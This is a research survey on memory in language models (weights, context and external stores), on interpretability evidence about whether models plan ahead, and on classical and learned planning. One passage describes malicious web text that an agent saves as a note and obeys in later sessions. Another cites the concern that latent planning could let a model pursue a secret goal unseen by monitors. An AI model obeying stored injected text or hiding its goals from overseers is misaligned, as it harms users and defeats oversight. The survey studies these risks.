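The boundary is easier to draw between steps than between stores. Indexing and searching happen in the external store, and reading happens in the context, so a finding about how models read prompts should also apply to fetched notes. For example, given the note "Ana is allergic to almonds", the file assistant should be able to answer both what Ana is allergic to and who is allergic to almonds, as models usually can with facts in a prompt, provided that its search finds the note from either word. A database that can look people up only by name would not find the note from "almonds".

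Zhou and colleagues compare the store to a shopping list, which turns recall into recognition without enlarging anyone's memory. On this view, the file assistant as a whole remembers the allergy, while the model inside it performs an easier task than the weights assistant.

### Are stored notes only memos?

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) argues that calling such a store "memory" confuses looking up a lesson with having learned it. The paper compares the store to a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps only when the writer consults it, while a lesson the writer has absorbed is always available. An agent may collect thousands of notes and perform much better with them, but it begins every session with the same weights, so without the notes it is no more capable than when it started.

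They also argue that notes can be an inefficient way to learn how things combine. Suppose an agent has to predict how any two of 20 drugs interact. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The agent stores *n* examples, each giving the result for a different pair, and the argument generously assumes that it always gets a stored pair right. For a new pair, the model has to work out the answer from the examples in its prompt, and the crucial assumption is that its accuracy on these is at most *a*, which is less than 1. With *N* pairs in total:

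overall accuracy ≤ *n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*) × *a*

To reach a target accuracy *t*, the agent therefore needs

*n* ≥ *N* × (*t* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

If the model gets half of the new pairs right and the target is 90%, the agent needs 190 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 152 stored examples. It would get those 152 right and half of the remaining 38, for a total of 171 out of 190, or 90%. Doubling the number of drugs to 40 raises the requirement to 624, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drugs.

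The result depends heavily on *a*:

| Accuracy on new pairs | Stored examples needed for 90% overall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 171 |
| 0.5 | 152 |
| 0.8 | 95 |
| 0.9 or higher | None required by the bound |

Training the weights could take far fewer examples if the interactions follow a simple rule. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that multiplies two numbers, adds a secret constant and takes the remainder after dividing by a prime. A learner that knows the form of the rule needs only one example to find the constant and answer for every pair. If the prime is 97, and 5 and 7 give 41, the constant must be 6, because 5 × 7 + 6 = 41.

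The comparison favours this learner, because it starts with the form of the rule. A model with fixed weights could also find the constant from one stored example if its prompt described the rule. Ordinary training may also fail to find a rule that generalises. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues described earlier, plain fine-tuning often generalised worse than putting the same facts in the prompt. The theorem shows that notes are inefficient when a model can't generalise from them, but whether it can has to be established separately for each task.

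Xu and colleagues concede most of this. They say that developers were right to ship retrieval, and that a model with fixed weights can apply an abstract rule it reads in a note. Better prompts, more examples or a better search can raise *a*, and once *a* reaches the target, the theorem no longer implies any disadvantage. They also accept that a search method that learns from experience is a form of lasting adaptation. They have not compared a fixed model with notes to one whose weights can change, using a leading model and equal computing resources. They say their claim about performance would be false in any domain where the fixed model consistently matched the other.

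The cited studies don't show that storing information in a model's weights is generally better or worse than storing it externally. One found that storing an agent's reflections in weights worked better than storing them externally, especially on new types of question. Others found that retrieval was particularly effective for supplying facts, and that models generalised similarly from examples in the prompt and from fine-tuning when the models and data were the same.

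The paper's security argument is more about persistence than learning. Malicious text in a web page normally affects only one session, but an agent that saves it as a note may follow it again later. If each visit to outside content had a 0.1% chance of leaving such a note, and nothing detected or removed it, the chance of at least one after 1,000 visits would be about 63%. The paper acknowledges that training on poisoned notes could spread the damage more widely and make it harder to undo.

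Whether an external store counts as memory depends on the definition. If memory requires a lasting change in the model itself, the store is only a memo. The store qualifies under the broader definition by Zhang and colleagues, which all four almond assistants meet. Xu and colleagues support their narrower use with a comparison to the brain, in which the hippocampus quickly records episodes and the neocortex slowly builds general knowledge from them. But this comparison also counts against the narrower use, because they liken the external store to the hippocampus, and psychologists regard what the hippocampus does as memory. Their own classification also lists external stores as "episodic" memory.

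The useful part of the distinction doesn't depend on the word "memory". People can test what the agent can still do without its notes, and the result predicts what will happen if a search of the notes fails or someone deletes them.

### Moving information from context into weights

Xu and colleagues recommend that agents keep using notes but also have a controlled way to train selected lessons into their weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Cortex*. A model reads a text, writes questions that the text might help answer, and answers them with the text in its prompt. A copy of the model then learns to produce the same answers without the text. Training also pushes the copy's internal values towards those of the original, and updates only small components added to the feed-forward layers.

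They measure success by how much of the text's benefit survives its removal:

consolidation rate = (score after training − score before) / (score with the text − score before)

If a model answers 10% of questions correctly alone, 90% with the text and 82% after training, then training raises the score by 72 percentage points and the text raises it by 80, so the rate is 72/80, or 90%. A separate retention rate measures how much of its performance on other tasks the model keeps.

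After 50 consecutive factual updates to a model with 14 billion parameters, the best version of Cortex had a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. The ROME editing method had a consolidation rate of 28.5%. The tests included rephrased questions and further inferences, so the model had learned to do more than repeat a sentence.

Results on other tasks were mixed. One model recovered over 90% of the benefit of documentation for new software packages when it learned the packages separately, but only 45 to 59% when it learned them together. On a set of airline and retail tasks, putting the text in the prompt raised success from 60% to 65%, but one version of Cortex lowered it to 56%. On simulated household tasks, two versions recovered almost all the benefit, but one retained 95% of the model's other abilities and the other only 23%.

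In another model, training on household tasks worked better than putting the text in the prompt. This seems to support Xu and colleagues' preference for weights, but the training also used records of successful attempts, so the model learned from more than the text.

The method shows that information can move from one place to another and still produce many of the same answers, but it doesn't show that the two places work alike. Because Cortex matches internal values as well as answers, there is some reason to expect similar processing in the later steps. But the copy has to produce those values without a passage to attend to, and the uneven results suggest that this is much harder for some tasks than others.

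Moving the information also has drawbacks. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed agents rely on stores that people can inspect, because facts in a model's weights are harder to check, update and delete. When Cortex trained models to refuse questions about particular people and things, the models' scores on related questions fell by roughly 9 to 20 points.

### Weights, context and stores compared

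Weights are fairly easy to separate from context and external stores using Michaelian's three questions. All three stores can perform the broad task of making past information available, but weights use a different procedure and different parts. Context and external stores are harder to separate from each other, because the result depends on where the analysis starts. A researcher who starts with the search will find two procedures, while one who starts after the scaffold has inserted the entry into the context will find one.

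Rupert's "tweak and extend" test gives more support to a broad category, since the lookup formula for weights and context also fits a store with embedding search. But the formula doesn't predict how to correct a fact, whether someone can delete it or whether the system can use it in reverse. For those questions, "memory" is too coarse a label, and it helps to know where the information is stored and which steps the system takes to use it.

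External stores can hold far more than a prompt, but retrieval limits how much a system can use at once. A system that fetches five entries at a time can't answer a question that needs six independent facts unless it searches again or stores the facts more compactly.

| | Weights | Context | External store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task? | Yes, if "making past information available" is enough | Yes, on the same broad description | Yes, on the same broad description |
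| Same procedure? | No: the model reconstructs the fact from the question and its training | Different from weights: the model reads the fact from the prompt or a running state | Partly shared with context: software searches first, then the model reads |
| Same implementation? | No: trained numbers | Different from weights: a cache or running state | Partly shared with context: files and search software, plus the context |
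| Persistence | Until further training or editing changes the weights | Usually until the session ends or the system drops the text | Across sessions, until someone deletes the entry |
| Updating | Needs training or editing, which can disturb other facts | A correction is easy to add, but may compete with the old statement | An entry is easy to edit, but old copies may still mislead the model |
| Deletion | Hard to carry out and verify | Possible by discarding the context, though a compressed cache may keep traces | Easiest to verify, if the operator also removes copies and summaries |
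| Capacity | Grows with the number of weights | Limited by the context window or the size of the running state | Large, but the system can insert only some entries at once |
| Reversal | Often fails if training gave the fact in one direction | Usually works while both parts are available in the prompt | Usually works if the search finds the entry from either part |

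## Planning inside a language model before it writes

Planning concerns output that a system has not produced yet, whereas memory concerns information it received earlier. Both raise the same difficulty, because different procedures can produce the same result. For example, researchers have given several models the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," for which a good second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

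A model that plans would choose "rabbit" before starting the line and build a sentence that leads to it, while one that improvises would write word by word up to "starving" and only then look for a word that makes sense and rhymes with "grab it". A reader can't tell from the finished line which happened. Any plan must be in the model's internal values, because the model runs no search program and writes no outline.

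Safety is another reason to look for such plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model that can plan without writing the plan down could pursue a secret goal without alerting the people who monitor its text.

### "Rabbit" before the line begins

Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its older models, plans its rhymes. Its researchers looked for features, patterns in a model's internal values that each tend to stand for one concept. To find them, they trained a second network, called a transcoder, to re-express the model's computations using a few of 30 million patterns at a time.

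Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line-break token, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) explain in *What's the plan?* that the change affected the middle of the line as well as its last word. The comparison "like a starving", which prepares for "rabbit", also disappeared.

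In another test, the researchers suppressed both words and strengthened a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. The ending changed only when they did this at the newline. Across 25 poems, strengthening the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes limits of the evidence. Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Both the model and the transcoder are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same system. Later studies have mostly used models with public weights.

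### A definition with two conditions

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a test that researchers can apply to any text a model writes. Under their definition, a model is planning for a later word if one of its features meets two conditions:

1. **Future-token encoding.** The feature represents the later word. To check this, researchers pass the feature's direction *d* (the list of numbers it adds to the internal values) through the model's output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The later word must be among the highest-scoring tokens.
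2. **Precursor influence.** Weakening the feature early changes what the model writes on the way to that word. Researchers subtract *αd* from the internal values at an earlier position, where *α* sets the strength, and let the model continue. The word it was about to write must change, at least one word between that and the later word must change, and the later word must disappear.

The Claude result fits this pattern. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write "a" where it would have written "like", then "powerful" in place of "starving", and "rabbit" never appeared. Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature represents the later word but affects the output only just before the model writes that word. They don't classify cases where the word was already in the prompt or where weakening the feature made the model write nonsense.

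The researchers gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Claude's line, but no feature met both conditions at any point in the line. In tracing what led to "habit", the researchers found one group of features that responded to sounds such as "et" and another that responded to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last step. The model seems to have combined a sound and a theme at that step, although the researchers treat this as a working hypothesis.

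The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python problems that it could solve and classified the model's approach on 24 of them. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11. In one problem, it had to sort a list of school subjects by their marks. Each entry was a pair such as ("English", 88), and Python counts from zero, so the mark was item 1. Just before the model wrote a comma after the name of the list, a feature for the "1" that it would need several tokens later was already active. When the researchers weakened this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and left out the instruction to sort by mark.

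Plans can also be wrong. Another problem asked for the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. A version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction training had a feature for the "2" in this formula and a competing feature for a minus sign. The minus-sign feature led the model to write a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote the correct formula.

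The version without instruction training solved all 11 problems on which the trained version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the trained version had planned. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training refines planning but does not create it. They found no clear rule for when the model would plan.

The definition can produce both false positives and false negatives. Some features passed the test even though only one of their ten highest-scoring tokens was the later word and the other nine seemed unrelated to the task. A model might also hold a plan in a form the test can't detect, for example spread across many features, none of which represents a particular word.

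### Information that a model holds but does not use

A simpler test for a plan would be to train a probe to predict the rhyme word from the internal values at the newline, but success would show only that a classifier can decode the word from those values. The model might never use that information. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

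Experiments have shown that networks carry information they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes could recover a property from a network well above chance even when the property was random noise irrelevant to the network's task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this can happen when information from earlier processing stays in the internal values although no later step reads it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) adds that a model may carry information about later text because it helps with the word being written now.

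A probe's output can also be correct when the model never represented the answer. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model that had chosen one path also represented the paths it had not taken. In one version of the experiment, the right unchosen path could be identified by elimination from the chosen one, so a successful probe would not have shown whether the model had considered the alternative. Sion distinguishes three claims that each need their own evidence: that a model contains information about a possible future, that it actively constructed that information, and that the information guided its choice. A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive, because the probe may be too weak.

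*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer way of reading a model's internal values, which turns them into ordinary sentences. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the method shows Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". This suggests that the 2025 result was not specific to one old model. As with earlier methods, though, only an intervention can show that the model uses the information in the readout.

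### The rhyme at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested for both kinds of evidence in the same 14 models. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and had 0.6 to 70 billion weights.

Each model completed 1,200 couplets. One probe was trained to predict the rhyme word from the model's internal values at the newline, and another from the values at the first word of the second line. If the rhyme is much easier to predict at the newline, the model has concentrated information there. This was true of the largest model in each family and of every Gemma-3 model. The newline's advantage in Gemma-3 grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. Probes on ordinary passages predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies, so this pattern was not a general feature of text.

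They intervened with activation patching on pairs of prompts. For example, they copied the activations at one position in "She felt a sudden sense of fear" into a run on "She felt a sudden sense of fright". In one case, the model then wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to patching at the newline. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line. Around layer 30 of 62, patching that word stopped working and patching the newline started to work, with a peak of 63% at layer 33. In the other models, the last word remained the place that mattered. The contrast is clearest when the researchers replaced the values in every layer at once:

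| Model | Rhyme easier to read at the newline? | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Yes | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 75% | 2% |

Based on the probe results alone, all four models would fall into one category. Ma and Rui suggest an explanation for why three of them contain information about the rhyme that they don't use. If the newline attends strongly to the last word, it will pick up that information whether or not any later step uses it.

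The researchers traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information from the last word to the newline. When they changed the last word's values and let the change reach the newline only through these five heads, the model produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the 63% they got by replacing everything at the newline in the best layer. Patching only the top one, two or three heads, or heads chosen at random, had almost no effect.

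The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the peak rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that the newline may have the influence they found only when someone patches new values into it. Their test doesn't cover the words in the middle of the line. It counts any ending with the new rhyme, so it can't show whether Gemma-3-27B represented a particular word at the newline or only a sound. A model could pass the test without meeting the second condition of Nainani and colleagues.

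Jacopin looked harder for a plan at the newline in four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In one experiment, he strengthened a feature for "around" at the newline and let Gemma 2 2B write the whole next line. Of the 720 lines, 703 began with "around", so the intervention had an effect. But the rhyme at the end did not change, as in "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

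Jacopin then ran a test that didn't use features. He took two poems that differed only in the word that set the rhyme, and replaced all the values at one poem's newline, in every layer, with those from the other. The rhyme shifted in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The values at the two newlines did differ, so the newline contained information about the rhyme word, but that information had no detectable effect on the line's ending. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" in these models, and doesn't claim to have refuted Anthropic's result for a much larger model.

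An earlier paper by Jacopin, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), first reported that two small models reproduced Anthropic's result, because steering worked at only one position in the prompt. According to a July 2026 correction, that position was the last token before the rhyme word, and steering at the newline had no effect. Steering just before the rhyme can push the model straight to a new word, so it would also work on a model that improvises, and the result is easy to mistake for evidence of planning.

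### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over a shorter distance, and their definition also has two parts. A model plans forward if its internal representation of a word causes it to write that word later. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to choose earlier words that suit that word. For example, a model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later. That would be forward planning without backward planning, because the model would probably have written "is" whatever the capital was.

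Planning can be tested with sentences in which an earlier word depends on a later one. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the model needs some information about the noun to choose between "a" and "an". Among the Qwen3 models tested, the two smallest always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it.

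Features for the upcoming noun, such as "accountant", were active before the model wrote the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had correctly chosen it. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had wrongly chosen another word, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The features had almost no effect when the right article was "a", probably because models are already more likely to write the more common article.

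When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for "accountant" while holding all the model's other features fixed, the effect on "an" became much weaker. Most of the effect must therefore pass through intermediate steps, such as features that promote an article, rather than come directly from a link between two words that often occur together. They also found similar features when a model had to finish "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". This makes it less likely that the model processes "an accountant" as one long word, with nothing to plan, because "is 1" is a much less plausible single unit. The evidence for a plan is therefore good, although the plan reaches only one word ahead.

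The same models did little to fit earlier words to a planned rhyme when they wrote couplets. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while they ordinarily rhyme about 60% of the time, so they plan forward. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not suit it any better than the words of the original line.

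The features suggest that this is because Qwen3 begins the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that detect the approaching line ending cause attention to retrieve the sound needed for the rhyme from the first line. This agrees with Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 relies on the last word of the first line throughout. A few features did show signs of planning, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

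### Why verdicts on the same models differ

By contrast, Maar and colleagues concluded that planning of this kind is universal in language models with at least a billion weights. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama families. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they calculated the average difference in a model's internal values between first lines ending in "-ain" and first lines ending in "-ick", and added it at one position. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model.

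They also tested whether the earlier words in the second line make its rhyme more likely. They took second lines the models had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the final word and the whole first line, and asked the model to supply the final word again. The model could then infer the rhyme only from the rest of the second line. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance.

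Maar and colleagues largely agree with Ma and Rui on what happens inside the models, but the two studies use different criteria for planning. Maar and colleagues also found that the last word of the first line has an effect in every model, and that the newline has a pronounced effect in only a few, including Gemma-3-27B. They count influence from either position as evidence of planning. Ma and Rui looked for a position where the model gathers information about the rhyme after reading the line, so they don't count a model that keeps going back to the last word as planning.

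The disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen is harder to resolve, because both studies tested whether the second line leads up to its rhyme, though in different ways. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the old and new lines, which may have hidden any smaller help from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed everything except the wording, but a model could pass their test by preparing only the last two or three words. In Gemma2-9B, the attention heads that carried the rhyme had most of their effect towards the end of the line, which fits this late preparation. If this explanation is right, many models prepare for a rhyme shortly before they reach it, and fewer shape a whole line around it, as Claude seems to have done with "rabbit".

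The verdict on Qwen3 thus depends on which test one applies:

| What counts as planning | Verdict on Qwen3 |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the rhyme more easily at the newline (Ma and Rui) | Yes, in the largest model |
| Patching the newline changes the rhyme (Ma and Rui) | No, at any size |
| Steering the last word changes the rhyme, and the line's own words point to it (Maar and colleagues) | Yes |
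| Steering rhyme features changes the rhyme, and the new line suits it better (Hanna and Ameisen) | The rhyme changes in larger models, but the line hardly adapts |
| Features for a noun determine the article before it (Hanna and Ameisen) | Yes, most reliably in the model with 14 billion weights |

Each of these verdicts is correct for its own test. Requiring the words in between to change is the most useful way to separate planning from improvisation, because a model that improvises could meet all the weaker requirements. A model that plans does not have to do so at the line break, so a study that looks only there could miss the plan.

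Whether a model appears to plan depends on the task as much as on the definition of planning. Gemma-2-2B planned some of its code but improvised its couplet, and Qwen3 planned its choice of "a" or "an" much better than its couplets. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that the task affects how far ahead a model's internal values carry information about its output. A model that plans in two tasks may use different parts for each. When Maar and colleagues steered models towards different answers to a question, the choice between "a" and "an" changed before the noun appeared, much as in the accountant example. But the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma2-9B contributed little to this change.

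Hanna and Ameisen describe such abilities as "piecemeal". They think a model learns to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with the tasks common in its training data. The successful cases share an outline in which features for the planned word activate other features that promote the words before it. At this level of detail, planning for an article and planning for a rhyme are the same procedure, just as the clock and pizza algorithms are the same if one ignores how each network adds its numbers.

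The outline supports some predictions, such as that suppressing a planned word early will change the words that lead up to it, but it does not show which parts of a model do the planning. To detect a change of rhyme in Gemma-3-27B before it appears, one could monitor five attention heads at the newline. The newline would be the wrong place to intervene in Qwen3-32B, and studying either model's couplets would not reveal where it plans its code.

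## Planning by search, in game-playing networks and in written steps

It is hard to tell whether a language model plans, because nobody wrote the procedure it follows. Classical planners are ordinary programs, so anyone can read the code to see how they find a plan. That makes them a useful standard of comparison for networks that learned to play games and for language models that write out their plans.

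### How a classical planner works

*Software Architecture for Next-Generation AI Planning Systems* (Graef and Georgievski, 2021) defines a planning problem as an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which hold afterwards. A plan is a series of actions that leads from the initial state to one that satisfies the goal. Most planners take problems written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation.

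The standard toy problem is Blocksworld. A robot hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It holds one block at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
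3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The order matters because a program that put A on B first would have to take A off again before it could move B for the other half of the goal.

Breadth-first search avoids this trap by listing all the states that are one action away, then those that are two actions away, and so on, skipping any it has already seen. In this problem it finds 2 new states after one action, then 3, 3, 5, 4 and 4 after each further action. The finished tower is among the last four, six actions from the start. With the initial state, that makes 22, which is every state that three blocks and one hand can be in. The method always finds a shortest plan if it has enough time and memory, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of blocks. Ten blocks can be arranged on the table in about 59 million ways.

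Planners therefore use a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance to the goal, to decide which states to examine first. A planner can get an estimate by assuming that anything that becomes true stays true. The hand then still counts as empty after it lifts C, so the estimate leaves out putting C down and comes to five actions instead of six. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found that one such estimate ranked problems by the length of their shortest plans with an average correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.40 for a neural network they had built for the same task.

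### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a branch

A chess program can't examine every position, and it has to allow for an opponent. Monte Carlo tree search gradually builds a tree of possible moves, concentrating on the promising branches. *Beyond Games* (2023) describes four phases that the program repeats. The program follows the tree down from the current position, adds new positions at the end of the branch, estimates their value, and uses the result to update every position on the way back up.

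At each fork on the way down, the program has to choose a branch. A common rule, which *A New Method for Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016) gives in full, is to take the branch *j* with the highest score:

score = *w*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ + *C* × √(ln *n* / *n*ⱼ)

Here *w*ⱼ is the total reward from the branch so far (such as the number of wins), *n*ⱼ is the number of times the program has visited the branch, *n* is the number of visits to the position above it, and *C* is a constant. The first term is larger for branches that have done well, and the second is larger for branches the program has rarely tried.

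Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. It tried one move 80 times and won 60% of the time, and tried a second move 20 times and won 50%. With *C* = 1, the moves score 0.84 and 0.98, so the program tries the second move next. That move looks weaker, but 20 visits are not much evidence against it.

Early versions of Monte Carlo tree search estimated a position's value by playing random games from it to the end, while newer ones use a neural network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains how this works in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela's network suggests which moves to explore and predicts who will win from each position the search reaches. The engine then plays the move the search has visited most often.

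### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error. The network had no built-in planner or simulator to predict what its moves would do.

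The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes on the network's internal values for each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if ever. These probes did far better than probes that received only the picture of the board. Together, their predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

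Bush and colleagues next tested whether changing these values would change the agent's moves. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and pushed the agent's first step towards the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. When the two routes were for a box instead of the agent, the figure was 56 to 81%. Adding random directions instead worked at most 34% of the time on average.

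Extra time also improved the plans. When the agent had to stand still for five steps at the start, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. Extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point in training when the probes could first decode its plans reliably.

The plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Bush and colleagues compared this to a parallel search from both ends, though they based the comparison on examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, supported the comparison by examining the weights of a similar network.

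That network keeps a separate grid of values for each direction. A high value on a square means a box there will move in that direction. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, from either end. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so another can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with higher values suppresses the other.

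Taufeeque and colleagues also wiped what these grids had stored from earlier steps, which lowered the share of levels solved by 58%. Wiping the network's other grids lowered it by 11%. They found the same structures in four more networks they trained separately.

Broadly described, this is the same procedure as a classical search from both ends. The network also tends to find short routes because they connect first, much as in breadth-first search. But a classical planner keeps a separate record of each state it reaches, whereas the network overlays many partial routes on a single representation of the board. The network also has only a partial model of what its moves do, and it is not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists.

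### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found a simpler ability in Leela's network. They switched off the tree search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, and they counted each player's turn as a separate move.

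Leela's network treats each square of the board as a token, so the researchers could patch one square at a time with values from a slightly altered position. Patching the square where the player's piece would land on the third move had an unusually large effect. In one of the later layers, it reduced the odds of the right first move by an average equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 unrelated squares had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. One attention head carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's, and a probe could read the third move with 92% accuracy.

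The researchers chose these puzzles because they were likely to need look-ahead, so the result doesn't show that the network looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of future moves up to the seventh, but the strength of these traces depended heavily on the type of position. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network represents alternatives as well as the line it follows.

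Leela's network can find a move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann and colleagues read out the move each layer would choose, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer and the final output did not. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate. When they repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead worked much as usual. Later layers increasingly gave more weight to safe moves than to sacrifices, and shifting the network's internal values in the opposite direction recovered 72% of the lost solutions.

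The full engine can recover them too, if it has enough time to search. The network usually rates the position after the right move higher than the one after the move it ranks first, but it can compare them only when given both positions, which the tree search supplies. On its own, the network meets Bush and colleagues' first condition for planning in these puzzles but fails the last one, because the plan doesn't determine its move.

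### Plans written out in words

When a language model reasons in writing, the plan is part of its context. The model can search in writing by going back to an earlier step, noticing a mistake and trying something else, but nothing requires it to. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) attributes models' failures in Blocksworld to the need to keep track of the blocks over many steps and to recover after a move that makes a necessary later step impossible.

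Older language models were bad at solving planning problems, but the best recent ones do it as well as specialised planners. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems from eight domains. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234.

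Systems with similar total scores may use different procedures. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On 45 problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. In Blocksworld, Gemini's reasoning text often followed a simple procedure of putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This procedure always works and needs hardly any search. It gives the shortest plan for the three-block problem above, but in other cases it takes apart stacks that were already right. The classical planners typically needed seconds on a single processor core, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips.

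Giving a model somewhere to record a search doesn't necessarily help. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 27 billion weights, which is small by current standards. In one condition, the model kept files of states to explore, states already visited, dead ends and possible answers, much as a search program would. Seven of the eight models that could use these files were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning.

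Huang and colleagues also found that larger models and written reasoning improved judgments about whether an action was possible and what it would change. The improvement was much smaller for judgments about whether a state was reachable, or which conditions every successful plan must meet at some point. A classical planner can answer both kinds of question from the same description of the actions.

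### Leaving the search to a solver

In another arrangement, the language model only translates a request from ordinary language into PDDL, and a classical planner finds the plan. If the translation is right, the planner's guarantees apply to the plan. Calling the planner is also a form of tool use.

If the formal description of the problem is wrong, the planner may return a correct plan for the wrong problem. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) tells its model, when checking a draft, not to leave out a block, treat a block in the middle of a stack as the base, or copy part of the goal into the starting arrangement. These instructions indicate what tends to go wrong. Such mistakes are errors in describing the problem rather than in planning, so a better search method wouldn't fix them.

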